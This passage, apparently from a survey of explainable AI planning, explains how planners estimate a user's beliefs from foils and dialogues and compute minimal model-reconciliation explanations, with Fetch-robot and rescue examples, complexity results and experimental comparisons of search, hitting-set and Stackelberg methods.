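Finding the smallest explanation is difficult when the user proposes several foils. Each proposition refutes some of them, and the planner needs the fewest propositions that together refute them all. This is the set cover problem, in which the goal is to cover a collection of elements with as few of the available subsets as possible. The researchers show that any set cover problem can be rewritten as an explanation problem, with a foil for each element and a proposition for each subset. Deciding whether an explanation with at most *k* propositions exists is therefore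 NP-complete, and finding the smallest explanation is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find the smallest explanation in polynomial time in every case.

The researchers therefore also offer a greedy algorithm. At each step, it picks the proposition with the lowest value of

cost of explaining the proposition ÷ number of remaining foils it refutes,

and it stops when no foils remain. For example, suppose a user proposes four foils. Fact A refutes the first three at a cost of 5, fact B refutes the first two at a cost of 4, and fact C refutes the last two at a cost of 4. The algorithm picks A, which costs 1.67 per foil, and then needs C for the fourth foil, for a total cost of 9. B and C together would have cost 8.

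Sreedharan and colleagues state that the greedy explanation's cost is at most ln *k* times the minimum, where *k* is now the largest number of foils that a single proposition refutes. This cannot be exactly right, because ln *k* is zero when *k* is 1. The standard bound for this algorithm is slightly higher, at 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*.

In practice the loss was small. On rover problems with four foils, the greedy algorithm took 49 seconds on average and an exact search took 204. The greedy explanations made 11.4 changes to the user's model, compared with 10.9 for the exact search and about 193 for explaining every listed proposition. With only one foil, the greedy algorithm was slower than the exact search on these problems because its preparatory calculations took more time than they saved.

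These tests measured speed and length, and a program generated the foils from randomly chosen models in the lattice, so every simulated user satisfied the method's main assumption. The researchers also ran a study with 28 students, who solved a puzzle game faster with simplified explanations than with full ones (164 seconds on average against 201). But the program in that study chose the level of detail from the step that had failed, without searching for the student's place in a lattice. The study supports simplified explanations, but it does not test whether a program can use foils to find a real person's place in the lattice correctly.

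### Updating an estimate during a dialogue

A foil rules out some of the possible user models but does not indicate which of the others is most likely. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, instead give every possible set of beliefs a probability and update it as the user and the system exchange arguments. An argument consists of premises and a conclusion that follows from them. The user rates each of the system's arguments and expresses some degree of certainty in their own. The same researchers published a revised version, called Persona, as Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*

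Both versions use the same update rule. Let P(m) be the current probability that the user's beliefs are *m*, let P(A) be the total probability of the belief sets in which the premises of argument *A* are true, and let p(A) be the probability that the user gives to the argument. The new probability of *m* is

p(A) × P(m) / P(A), if the premises of *A* are true in *m*,

(1 − p(A)) × P(m) / (1 − P(A)), if they are not.

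After the update, the belief sets that fit the argument have a total probability of p(A), whatever their total was before. The user's latest answer therefore replaces the earlier estimate for that argument. The relative probabilities stay the same among the belief sets that fit the argument, and among those that don't.

In a constructed example, the robot does not know whether the commander believes the south corridor is clear, or whether the commander believes the robot is narrow enough to fit through it. It starts by giving the four possible combinations equal probability. The commander argues, with 90 percent certainty, that the robot should take the corridor because it is clear and the robot fits. The robot replies that rubble blocks the corridor, which the commander considers 70 percent likely.

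| What the commander believes | At the start | After the commander's argument | After the robot's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor clear, robot fits | 0.25 | 0.900 | 0.289 |
| Corridor clear, robot does not fit | 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Corridor blocked, robot fits | 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.350 |
| Corridor blocked, robot does not fit | 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.350 |

The robot now correctly estimates that the commander has mostly accepted the news about the rubble. But its estimate that the commander believes the robot fits has also fallen, from 93 to 64 percent, although the reply had nothing to do with the robot's width. It fell because the first update divided the remaining 10 percent equally among the other three combinations, since the robot had no information about which premise the commander was less sure of. Tang and colleagues mention a related limitation in the 2024 paper: a low rating for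 an argument does not show which part of it the user doubts.

The 2025 version also allows for the fact that people use confidence ratings differently. It converts a stated confidence σ into a probability with two personal parameters. The parameter *s* is the rating that a person gives to even odds, and *r* controls how strongly their ratings distort the probabilities. For ratings above *s*, the conversion is

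p = 1/2 + 1/2 × ((σ − s) / (1 − s))^(1/r),

and a matching formula covers lower ratings. With *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 1.5, a stated confidence of 0.6 becomes a probability of about 0.67. The system chooses the values of *s* and *r* that best fit the person's earlier answers.

Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and kept the data from 184. Participants discussed with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. In each of up to five rounds, they rated an argument from the assistant, chose one of three counterarguments and ranked four possible views of the venue. The researchers compared these rankings with those Persona computed from the dialogue.

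Persona matched the participants' rankings significantly better than two earlier methods in every round tested. The personal parameters helped less consistently. In rounds two to four, Persona did better than both a version with the same parameters for everyone and a version with no conversion, although some of these differences were barely significant (p = 0.043 and 0.047). In round five it was not significantly better than either. Nor was it significantly better than the version without conversion at estimating how strongly people believed individual arguments (p = 0.57). The update rule may therefore account for much of the improvement over the earlier methods.

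The 2024 study, with 143 usable participants, gives a better idea of how accurate the estimates were in absolute terms. Of the correlations between the computed and actual rankings, 55 percent were 0.75 or higher, compared with 46 to 50 percent for the simpler methods. With only four views to rank, a random order would reach that level about one time in six. The estimates were therefore informative about the participants, but often wrong.

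Neither study involved a plan, and the 2025 paper leaves planning to future work. Participants chose their arguments from prepared lists, so the system did not have to interpret free-form speech. A commander could object in words that match no listed argument. The number of possible belief sets also doubles with each uncertain proposition, so 30 of them give more than a billion sets.

### When the user knows something the planner does not

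The lattice method assumes that the user's knowledge is a subset of the planner's model. The 2018 paper explicitly covers only users whose understanding is incomplete but not wrong. This assumption is reasonable for a novice watching a well-tested machine, but much less so in a semi-autonomous team, where the user takes part because they may know things that are missing from the planner's model.

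The lattice does not contain the model held by the commander from the earlier example, who can see on a camera that a door is jammed. Suppose the commander proposes a longer route that avoids the door. In the planner's model the door is open, so both routes work and the commander's is longer. Removing propositions from that model cannot produce one in which the door is jammed. No model in the lattice therefore gives the commander a reason to prefer the longer route, and the planner may conclude that he or she has misjudged the distance.

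In 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues partly relaxed the assumption by allowing users to have false beliefs. The planner treats every proposition in its model as one the user may have misunderstood. It can still find facts that refute the foil, although the foil no longer reliably shows how much the user knows. But the planner can check beliefs only against its own model, so it would treat the commander's correct belief about the door as an error and try to correct it. The method also still assumes that the user has no propositions the planner lacks. It therefore doesn't cover the worker who knows that freshly printed parts are hot, because the printer robot has no proposition for temperature.

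The dialogue method can represent a commander's belief that the door is jammed if the designers included a proposition for it. Its update rule does not treat the user as less informed than the system. However, the user and the system must use the same list of propositions, so the method cannot represent the worker's belief about temperature either. It also estimates only what the user believes. If the commander is 90 percent certain that the door is jammed, the robot becomes better at predicting the commander's objections, but its own model still represents the door as open.

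Labels avoid the subset assumption because they do not represent beliefs. If commanders repeatedly mark routes through the jammed door as senseless, the planner may learn to avoid those routes, which is the right response even though its model doesn't include the jam. But it would learn to avoid a working door in the same way if the commanders wrongly thought it was jammed.

Work on assistive robots starts from the case where the user knows more than the robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* lists the ways a user may overestimate what the robot knows, for example when they ask for a cup it has not detected. A language model infers the mismatch from the user's question, so the robot does not have to represent the user's expectations as a simplified copy of its own model.

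A planner that uses a lattice could at least detect when a user does not fit it. If no model in the lattice makes the user's proposal look better than the planner's own plan, the user may have miscalculated or may have a preference the model leaves out. But the user may know something missing from the planner's model, so asking why they prefer their plan would be safer than trying to refute it.

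## Computing the smallest correction to the user's model

Once a planner has an estimate of the user's model, it can explain an optimal plan by telling the user about every difference from its own model. The plan will then look optimal to the user, because the two models match, but many of the differences may have no bearing on the plan. Research on model reconciliation therefore aims to find the smallest set of facts that would make the plan look optimal to the user. The methods below assume that the estimate of the user's model is correct; an uncertain estimate calls for other kinds of explanation.

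### The model reconciliation problem

A model reconciliation problem consists of the planner's model, the planner's estimate of the user's model, and a plan π that is optimal in the planner's model. Chakraborti and colleagues count a set of corrections E as an explanation if it narrows the gap between the cost of π and the cost of the best plan in the user's model:

C(π, M_user + E) − C*(M_user + E) < C(π, M_user) − C*(M_user)

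The explanation is complete if it closes the gap, so that

C(π, M_user + E) = C*(M_user + E).

The user may still have false beliefs after a complete explanation, but none that make another plan look better.

To search for E, a program must divide a planning model into parts it can change separately. Chakraborti and colleagues convert each model into a set of features. Each feature records a single fact, which may be that a proposition holds at the start, that the goal includes it, that an action has it as a precondition, adds it or deletes it, or that an action has a certain cost. The differences between two models are the features that appear in only one of them.

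A correction to the user's model either adds a feature found only in the planner's model or removes one found only in the user's. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), which solves the problem with logic programs, represents an explanation as two sets, the facts to insert and the facts to remove. Every correction must agree with the planner's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, a planner could justify its plan with statements that are false in its own model. Even with the rule, an explanation can pass on errors in the planner's model to the user.

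### Searching through models of the Fetch robot

The example of the Fetch robot shows how the search works. The user expects three steps (pick up the block, move, put it down), and the robot adds a fourth by tucking its arm before it moves. Each action costs 1. The two models differ in three features:

```
move-has-precondition-hand-tucked
move-has-precondition-crouched
tuck-has-add-effect-crouched
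```

The last feature is there because the robot rests its arm on its base when tucking it, which also lowers the torso, so the robot doesn't need its separate crouch action. The user knows that the robot can tuck and crouch, but not that it must be tucked and crouched to move, or that tucking also makes it crouch.

With three differences, there are 2³ = 8 sets of corrections that the robot could give.

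| What the user has learned | Cost of the robot's plan | Cost of the cheapest plan | Is the robot's plan optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | no |
| Moving needs a tucked arm | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Moving needs a crouch | fails | 4 | no |
| Tucking lowers the torso | 4 | 3 | no |
| Moving needs a tucked arm and a crouch | fails | 5 | no |
| Moving needs a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | 4 | yes |
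| Moving needs a crouch; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | 4 | yes |
| All three facts | 4 | 4 | yes |

The 2017 method searches through these models in order of the number of corrections. In this model-space search, each state is a whole planning model, and each step changes one feature:

1. Start with the user's model and no corrections.
2. Take the untested model with the fewest corrections and compute the cost of its cheapest plan.
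3. If the robot's plan works in that model at the same cost, stop and return the corrections.
4. Otherwise, make a new model for each remaining difference by correcting that difference alone, and go back to step 2.

The program tests every model with one correction before any model with two, so the first set of corrections that succeeds is a minimally complete explanation. For the Fetch robot, that explanation is the single fact that its arm must be tucked for it to move.

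If the optimal plan in the current model is better than the robot's plan, the program starts each level by testing corrections to the actions in those two plans. Correcting any other action would leave both plans unchanged, so the robot's plan would still be worse.

When a user thinks a plan is impossible, showing that it is possible may not be enough, because the same correction can make a better plan seem possible too. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) explain this problem in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a longer treatment of the same method. Suppose the commander outside a damaged building believes that the door to the east wing is locked, and so expects the robot to go around the outside. The robot plans to go through the wing, so it tells the commander that the door is open. But the commander's old map also shows a short corridor behind the door,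 and that corridor has since collapsed. The robot's route now looks possible but longer than necessary, so the robot has to mention the collapse as well.

An explanation can leave out the fact that rules out the user's preferred plan. In another example from Sreedharan and colleagues, rubble blocks the route the commander expects the robot to take, while the robot's chosen route is open but appears blocked on the commander's map. The robot only needs to report that its chosen route is open, because that route is then the best one even if the other is clear. The commander still believes that the blocked route is passable. This doesn't affect the current plan, but it could cause harm if the commander later sent a rescuer that way.

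### Explanations that later facts cannot undo

A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the user learns something else that is true. Suppose the Fetch robot has explained that moving requires a tucked arm, and the user then reads in the manual that moving also requires a crouch. The user still doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso. In the user's model, the robot must now both tuck and crouch before it moves, so the task takes five steps and the robot's four-step plan looks impossible.

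Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if the plan stays optimal no matter what else the user learns from the planner's model. The shortest such explanation is called a minimally monotonic explanation. In their Fetch robot example, it consists of two facts, that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that the robot must crouch to move. If the user later learns that the arm must also be tucked before the robot moves, the four-step plan is still optimal.

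The same definition also allows a different pair, in which tucking lowers the torso and moving needs a tucked arm. The published pair leaves the user believing that a crouch alone would be enough. In that user's model, a plan that replaces the tuck with a crouch also costs 4, so the robot's plan only ties for best. A user who operated the robot directly could choose the crouch, and the robot could not drive safely with its arm out. The pair that mentions the tucked arm prevents this mistake, but the definition treats both pairs as equally good because it requires only that no plan cost less than the robot's.

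To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the program starts from the planner's model and works toward the user's. It looks for the largest set of differences it can leave uncorrected while the plan stays optimal, no matter how many of them are corrected later. In the Fetch example, it can leave out the fact that moving requires a tucked arm or the fact that moving requires a crouch, but not both, because the three-step plan would then become possible again. If it leaves out the effect of tucking, the plan fails, so it discards every larger set that also leaves out that effect. The largest set therefore contains one fact, and the program has to explain the other two.

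A minimally monotonic explanation is at least as long as a minimally complete one, but does not necessarily contain it. In the published Fetch robot example, the minimally monotonic explanation is a pair of corrections that does not include the tucked arm, the only correction in the minimally complete explanation.

### Four kinds of explanation compared

Two simpler kinds of explanation require no search. A model patch explanation gives the user every difference between the models, and a plan patch explanation gives only those that concern an action in the plan.

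| Explanation | Facts in the Fetch example | Is the plan always optimal afterward? | Can later true facts undo it? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | 3 | yes | no | a direct comparison of the models |
| Plan patch | 3 | no | yes | a direct comparison of part of the models |
| Minimally complete | 1 | yes | yes | a search from the user's model |
| Minimally monotonic | 2 | yes | no | a search from the planner's model |

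The plan patch can be too long and still leave out what matters. In the Fetch example it contains all three differences, because they all concern tucking or moving. Suppose the user also thinks the robot can push the block to B in one step, but the floor is too rough. The robot's plan doesn't involve pushing, so the plan patch omits this difference and the user still prefers pushing. The planner does compare the two models, but only on the actions in its own plan, so the plan patch has a milder form of the soliloquy's weakness.

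In their 2017 experiments, Chakraborti and colleagues measured how much shorter the computed explanations were. They tested four problems in each of three standard planning domains: BlocksWorld, where a robot arm stacks blocks; Rover, where vehicles explore a planet; and Logistics, where trucks and aircraft deliver packages. They made each user's model by deleting random preconditions and effects from the planner's model.

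| Domain | Total differences | Plan patch | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 4–8 | 2–3 (12–127 seconds) | 3–5 (305–1,101 seconds) |
| Rover | 10 | 9–10 | 1–2 (13–105 seconds) | 1–2 (2,018–3,801 seconds) |
| Logistics | 5 | 5 | 4–5 (71–100 seconds) | 4–5 (9–14 seconds) |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, the user needed to hear only a small part of the differences. In Logistics nearly every difference mattered, so the search produced explanations little shorter than the full list. The minimally monotonic explanations, which add stability, were as short as the minimally complete ones in Rover and Logistics, although in Rover the program took up to an hour to find them. In Logistics it found them faster than the minimally complete ones, because leaving out almost any single fact spoiled the plan and the search from the planner's side ended after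 a few tests.

The search for minimally complete explanations slowed down sharply as the models diverged. In a separate set of BlocksWorld problems, with newly generated user models, the times in seconds were:

| Problem | 3 differences | 5 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 48.4 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 109.4 | 600.1 | 6,849.9 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 15.4 | 23.3 | 264.2 |
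| 4 | 18.5 | 110.2 | 606.8 | 6,803.6 |

The longest search took nearly two hours. Ten differences allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models, and the program has to solve an optimal planning problem for each one it tests. But the time doesn't depend only on the number of differences. With ten differences each, Problem 1 took less than a minute and the BlocksWorld problems in the earlier table took about two minutes at most. The program finishes sooner if a short explanation exists and the planning problems it must solve to find it are easy.

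Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a shortcut that replaces the test for optimality with three quicker checks. The plan must work in the corrected model. Either its cost must be lower there than before the correction, or the user's expected plan must no longer work. Every action in the plan must also produce something that a later action or the goal needs. These checks can accept a plan that is not optimal. In two Logistics problems, the shortcut returned three facts, while the smallest complete explanation had five, so the user could still have found a better plan. The shortcut cut the time on those problems from roughly 100 seconds to 36, but saved almost no time in BlocksWorld and Rover.

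### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, later proved that deciding whether an explanation with exactly *k* corrections exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Deciding whether any explanation exists is trivial, because the planner can always list every difference between the models, in time proportional to their size.

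A problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ involves deciding whether some choice meets a condition for every possible response. Here the choice is a set of corrections, and the responses are all the plans shorter than the robot's. The corrections must make the robot's plan work and leave no shorter plan that works. A correct answer to a problem in the better-known class NP can be checked quickly, but checking a set of corrections is hard because it means ruling out every shorter plan. Computer scientists generally expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to be harder than those in NP.

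The problem would be harder if the robot's plan were not given. Plans can in general be exponentially long, but here the program needs to consider only plans shorter than the one the robot has already found. This limit keeps the problem at the "choice and reply" level and allows it to be translated into a logical formula of manageable size. The problem's complexity still suggests that no method will be fast in every case, so the practical comparison is between methods that are slow in different cases.

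### Explanations as logical proofs

One group of methods replaces the planning models with knowledge bases, which are sets of logical formulas. An established technique translates a planning problem with a fixed number of steps into formulas with true-or-false variables, one for each action and each proposition at each point in time. A typical formula is "if the robot moves at step 2, its arm is tucked at step 2". Other formulas require that only one action happens at a time, and that a proposition changes only if some action changes it.

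The statement to explain is then a logical claim. For the Fetch robot, part of the claim is that the block cannot reach B within three steps. The claim follows from the planner's knowledge base but not from the user's. An explanation is a set of the planner's formulas that makes the claim follow from the user's knowledge base too.

The algorithm in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2020) uses failed attempts to narrow the search. In the Fetch example, it first tests the user's knowledge base with no additions and finds that a three-step plan is still possible. It then adds as many of the planner's facts as it can without ruling out such a plan. It can add the fact that tucking lowers the torso, but neither of the two facts about moving. Every explanation must therefore include at least one of those two, so the algorithm records them as a group.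 At each later attempt, it tests a smallest set that contains at least one fact from every recorded group (a minimum hitting set). It therefore never tests the fact about tucking on its own, which a search in order of size may do.

An optimal plan must reach the goal, and no shorter plan can do so. The fact that moving needs a crouch rules out every three-step plan, but it also makes the robot's own plan fail in the user's model. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, define validity and optimality separately. A plan is valid if at least one assignment of truth values satisfies the knowledge base, includes the plan's actions and reaches the goal. It is optimal if it is valid and the goal is false at every earlier step in every assignment that satisfies the knowledge base.

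New formulas can also contradict old ones. The Fetch user's knowledge base contains the formula that the torso goes down only if the robot crouches. Once the user learns that tucking also lowers the torso, that formula must be removed. The 2022 method finds many such conflicts in advance. It computes the truth values of the relevant propositions during the robot's plan, then replaces each of the user's formulas that is false under those values. This is fast, but it may correct formulas that did not matter to the plan.

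Vasileiou and colleagues also point out that "smallest" can mean several things. A program can count all the formulas in the argument, only those new to the user, or individual symbols. Counting only the new formulas favors a short message, while counting all of them favors an argument the user can follow from start to finish, including the parts they already know. The 2017 search counts each new fact once, but it can also weight some facts more heavily than others.

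In tests on BlocksWorld problems with six-action plans, the 2017 search took half a second to find two-fact explanations and 500 seconds to find ten-fact ones. The 2022 logical method took about one second in both cases. But when the plans for two-fact explanations grew from 6 to 26 actions, the logical method's time rose from 1 to 70 seconds, because each additional step adds a copy of every formula. The 2017 search still took one second or less.

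The same paper reports a problem with the usual way of creating test cases, which is to delete random facts from the user's model. In almost all the cases the researchers had generated this way up to that point, the user's best plan was at least as long as the robot's. Simulated users rarely saw a better alternative; more often, they could not see how the robot's plan would work. The tests therefore measured explanations of validity much more than explanations of optimality. The 2017 experiments deleted facts in a similar way and may have had the same bias.

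Vasileiou and colleagues then built problems in which the user's model allowed a set number of shorter plans, none of which worked in reality. Ruling out six of them took the 2017 search about 1,230 seconds and the logical method 11. With ten, the 2017 search exceeded the 1,500-second limit, while the logical method needed about 840 seconds. The explanations also grew from two facts to ten, so the false alternatives may not be the only cause of the slowdown. In the paper's BlocksWorld tests, explanations of six facts took the 2017 search anywhere from 9 to 869 seconds. Still, the theory was designed for users who see a better plan that would fail, and explaining that case can take a long time.

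### Turning the explanation problem into a planning problem

In *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) translate the whole problem into a form that existing planners can solve. They note that most earlier methods relied on a blind search through models.

Their main translation uses Stackelberg planning, in which a leader acts first and a follower then tries to reach a goal. The leader wins if it leaves the follower without a plan. In the translated problem, the leader proposes an explanation and the follower tries to refute it:

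1. The leader chooses at most *k* corrections. Each one changes two identical copies of the user's model.
2. The leader carries out the robot's plan in one copy.
3. The follower wins immediately if the plan failed there or did not reach the goal.
4. Otherwise, the follower tries to reach the goal in the other copy with fewer actions than the robot's plan has.

If the follower cannot win, the corrections are a complete explanation. In the Fetch example with *k* = 1, if the leader chooses the fact that moving needs a crouch, the robot's plan fails and the follower wins. If the leader chooses the tucked arm, the robot's plan works and the follower cannot deliver the block in three actions. The game consists of a choice followed by a reply, which is also the structure of the class Σ₂ᵖ. Deciding whether a Stackelberg problem with plans of limited length has a solution is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

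The translation covers only differences in the initial state, but a program can turn a difference in an action into a difference in the initial state by adding a switch. For example, the move action requires a tucked arm only if the switch "moving needs a tucked arm" is on. The planner's model starts with the switch on, and the user's starts with it off. The translation of annotated models into conformant planning uses the same method, with a hidden proposition for each uncertain part of an action.

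The other translation uses fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, in which an action can have several possible outcomes and a solution must succeed whichever of them occurs. Here these outcomes replace the follower. After the robot's plan, a series of special actions runs through every possible shorter sequence, and the explanation is correct only if none of these sequences reaches the goal. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024) describes a simple translation from Stackelberg planning to FOND planning, though FOND planning is harder in general. Sreedharan and Bercher included the FOND translation because researchers have spent much longer improving FOND planners than Stackelberg planners.

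Both translations were tested on 100 problems from four domains, with a 30-minute limit per problem. The user's model differed from the planner's in five randomly chosen facts about the initial state. The baselines were the hitting-set algorithm and a breadth-first version of the 2017 search.

| Method | Problems solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Stackelberg translation | 100 |
| Breadth-first search through models | 100 |
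| Hitting-set algorithm | 70 |
| FOND translation | 18 |

The FOND translation did badly because each special action needs a separate outcome for every action in the domain, and the largest problems had more than 12,000 actions. The hitting-set algorithm was the fastest method in BlocksWorld, averaging one to three seconds, but it failed on the largest Rover problems and on nearly all problems in Zenotravel, an air travel domain.

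The Stackelberg translation and the breadth-first search were each faster on half of the 20 groups of problems. In BlocksWorld, where the smallest explanations contained about three facts on average, the Stackelberg translation took 2 to 7 seconds and the breadth-first search took 9 to 16. In one Zenotravel group with explanations of about two facts, the breadth-first search took 17 seconds and the Stackelberg translation took 235. Sreedharan and Bercher attribute the breadth-first search's success to the short explanations.

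The number of differences probably mattered as well. Five differences allow only 32 models, so the breadth-first search never had to test more than that. The searches that took nearly two hours in 2017 involved up to 1,024 models. The 2026 experiments therefore do not cover the conditions under which the simple search is known to be slow, where the Stackelberg translation may have a larger advantage. The simple search is a reasonable choice for a planner that can list only a few differences between its model and the user's.

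### Users who cannot find optimal plans

All these methods assume that the user can find the best plan in their own model. This is demanding, because even checking that a given plan is optimal is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Real users will fall short of this assumption in two ways that need different remedies.

Some users will not notice a better plan that their model allows. The planner would then correct a belief that never caused an objection. For such users, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest counting the plan as explained if its cost in the user's model is within some margin δ of that of the best plan there.

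|C(π, M_user + E) − C*(M_user + E)| < δ

A margin of one or two actions seems sensible for a long rover mission but works poorly for the Fetch robot. The four-step plan is only one action worse than the best plan in the user's model, so with a margin of 2, no explanation would be needed. But the user can object to the tucking without solving a planning problem, just by imagining the plan without that step and seeing that, as far as they know, it still works. A single margin cannot distinguish an inefficiency that is hard to find from an obviously superfluous step.

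Other users will learn the right facts and still not see why the plan is best. A commander who hears that a passage has opened may not work out that it shortens the route by ten minutes. Model reconciliation cannot help further, because the models now agree on everything relevant. The planner would have to show step by step how the plan compares with the alternatives, so the older kind of explanation, which derives a plan's merits from the planner's own model, is useful again.

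If the user names the alternative they have in mind, the planner can avoid the assumption. It then needs only corrections that make its own plan work and cost less than that alternative. It checks a candidate explanation by running both plans through the corrected model, rather than ruling out every shorter plan. However, the user may then propose another alternative, whereas a complete explanation covers all of them in advance.

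### Explaining something other than optimality

An explanation is guaranteed to exist only if the plan is optimal in the planner's model. If it is not, even giving the user the planner's entire model fails, because the user can then see that a better plan exists. Many planners used in practice produce plans that are good enough but not necessarily optimal, so a complete explanation in this sense may not exist for those plans.

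A more modest aim is to explain only that a plan is valid, meaning that it reaches the goal. This may be enough for a user who doubts that the plan will work. Vasileiou and colleagues explain validity for hybrid systems, such as generators whose fuel runs down continuously, because finding optimal plans for them is often infeasible. Their method took less than a second to explain the validity of most of the hybrid plans they tested. But explaining validity wouldn't help the Fetch robot's user, who already agrees that the four-step plan works and wants to know why it includes the tucking.

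*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* takes a different approach. If the user asks why the plan does not use some other action, the system builds a hypothetical model that requires that action, computes a new plan and shows how the two plans differ. This method does not require an optimal plan or an estimate of the user's model. The comparison can show that the alternative takes longer or that the planner found no plan using that action, but it does not identify the false belief that made the alternative attractive.

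*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* also criticizes the focus on optimality, but for the opposite reason. A robot that perceives its surroundings through cameras keeps changing its model, and the user may be wrong about objects that the current plan doesn't involve. The system therefore aims to reconcile the robot's and the user's entire models of the situation. This may spare the user a surprise on the next task, but it gives up the brevity that the minimal explanations were meant to achieve.

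The search does not depend on cost. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a program can replace the test for optimality with another measure, such as how closely the plan resembles what the user expects, and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. If a commander cares more about the risk to the robot than the number of steps, for example, the planner could look for the smallest set of facts that makes its route the safest one in the commander's model. The planner would first need information about which measure the commander uses, and the only features of the user's model that record this are the costs of the actions.

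## Explaining when the user's beliefs are uncertain

The searches for a smallest correction start from a single model of the user. A planner seldom has one, because foils, questionnaires and dialogues all leave some of the user's beliefs uncertain. In *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) therefore compute explanations for a set of possible user models.

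Their main example is a rescue in which a robot at point P1 of a damaged building has to collect data at P5. The robot has four doubts about what its commander believes:

- whether the path from P1 to P9 is open
- whether the path from P4 to P5 is open
- whether the robot can use its hands
- whether the robot needs its hands to clear rubble

Each doubt has two possible answers, so the commander may hold any of 2⁴ = 16 models.

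### Why a separate explanation for each model can fail

The robot could compute a minimally complete explanation for each of the sixteen models, but it would not know which one to give. Giving several is also risky, because an explanation that justifies the plan in one model can undermine it in another.

This can happen even with the Fetch robot, which tucks its arm before it drives. Suppose the only doubt is whether the user knows that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

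| What the robot says | User who knows about the torso | User who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Moving needs a tucked arm | plan is optimal | plan is optimal |
| Moving needs a crouch | plan is optimal | plan fails |
| Both | plan is optimal | plan fails |

Either fact is enough for the informed user, so a program that considers only this user may choose to mention the crouch. The uninformed user would then think the plan impossible, even if the robot also mentioned the tucked arm. Only the statement that moving needs a tucked arm works for both users. It is a conformant explanation, meaning a single set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in every model the user might hold.

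### Two models instead of sixteen

Sreedharan and colleagues represent the robot's uncertainty about the user's beliefs with an annotated model of the user, in the same format that designers use for gaps in the planner's own model. Here, the probability of each possible condition is the robot's confidence that the user believes it. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the completions in which the explanation makes the plan optimal. A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1, but this covers only the uncertainty included in the annotated model.

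Checking every completion would mean solving an optimal planning problem for each one. The method checks two extreme completions instead.

| Possible condition | Most permissive model | Most restrictive model |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the initial state | true | false |
| Part of the goal | left out | included |
| Precondition | left out | included |
| Effect that adds a proposition | included | left out |
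| Effect that deletes a proposition | left out | included |

Preconditions and goals never require a proposition to be false, so extra true propositions cannot block a plan. A plan that works in the restrictive model therefore works in every completion, and a plan that works in at least one completion also works in the permissive model.

Now suppose that the robot's plan π is optimal in the permissive model and works in the restrictive one. If actions cost the same in every completion, then for any completion M

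C(π) = C*(M_permissive) ≤ C*(M) ≤ C(π).

The equality holds because π is optimal in the permissive model. The first inequality holds because every plan that works in M is also available in the permissive model. The second holds because π works in M, so the minimum cost there cannot exceed the cost of π. Both ends of the chain are the same number, so π is optimal in M.

In the Fetch example, tucking lowers the torso in the permissive model but not in the restrictive one. The statement about the tucked arm passes both tests. The statement about the crouch makes the plan optimal in the permissive model, but the plan still fails in the restrictive one. If the uncertainty were instead about whether the user knew that moving needs a crouch, no single fact would pass both tests, and the shortest conformant explanation would contain two facts.

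An extreme model may describe an impossible situation, such as a BlocksWorld in which picking up a block leaves it both in the gripper and on the table. Sreedharan and colleagues expect the reconciliation process to deal with such contradictions. Still, the plan has to be optimal in a model no sensible user would hold, which could make the explanation longer than necessary.

### The search and its three-line explanation

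The search tries sets of corrections in order of size, as it does for a minimally complete explanation, but it applies each set to both the permissive and the restrictive model. It then finds an optimal plan in the corrected permissive model and runs the robot's plan in the corrected restrictive one. It stops when the robot's plan works in the restrictive model and is as good as the optimal plan from the permissive one.

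Each set requires only one optimal planning problem, however many users are possible, because running a given plan is quick. In the rescue, the search returns three corrections:

1. The robot cannot use its hands.
2. The robot needs its hands to clear rubble.
3. The path from P1 to P9 is blocked.

The first two lines depend on each other because a commander who thinks the robot can clear rubble without hands would not care that its hands don't work. The explanation leaves out the path from P4 to P5, so the plan must be optimal whether or not the commander thinks that path is open.

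The commander already knew the second line. The robot had to include it because some of the sixteen models lack it. (The paper also describes the commander as wrongly believing that the path from P1 to P9 is unusable, which does not fit the third line. The explanation makes sense only if the path really is blocked and the commander might think it open.)

Sreedharan and colleagues warn that redundant statements can annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot. One remedy is to give corrections of uncertain beliefs a larger penalty, so that the search is more likely to select corrections of mistakes the robot is sure about. But an explanation made up only of such corrections may not exist.

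### Asking before explaining

The robot can also question the user through a conditional explanation, a tree in which the robot either states a correction or asks whether the user holds a certain belief, and the answer determines the next step. Either answer removes the uncertainty about that belief, so the permissive and restrictive models are then the same on that point.

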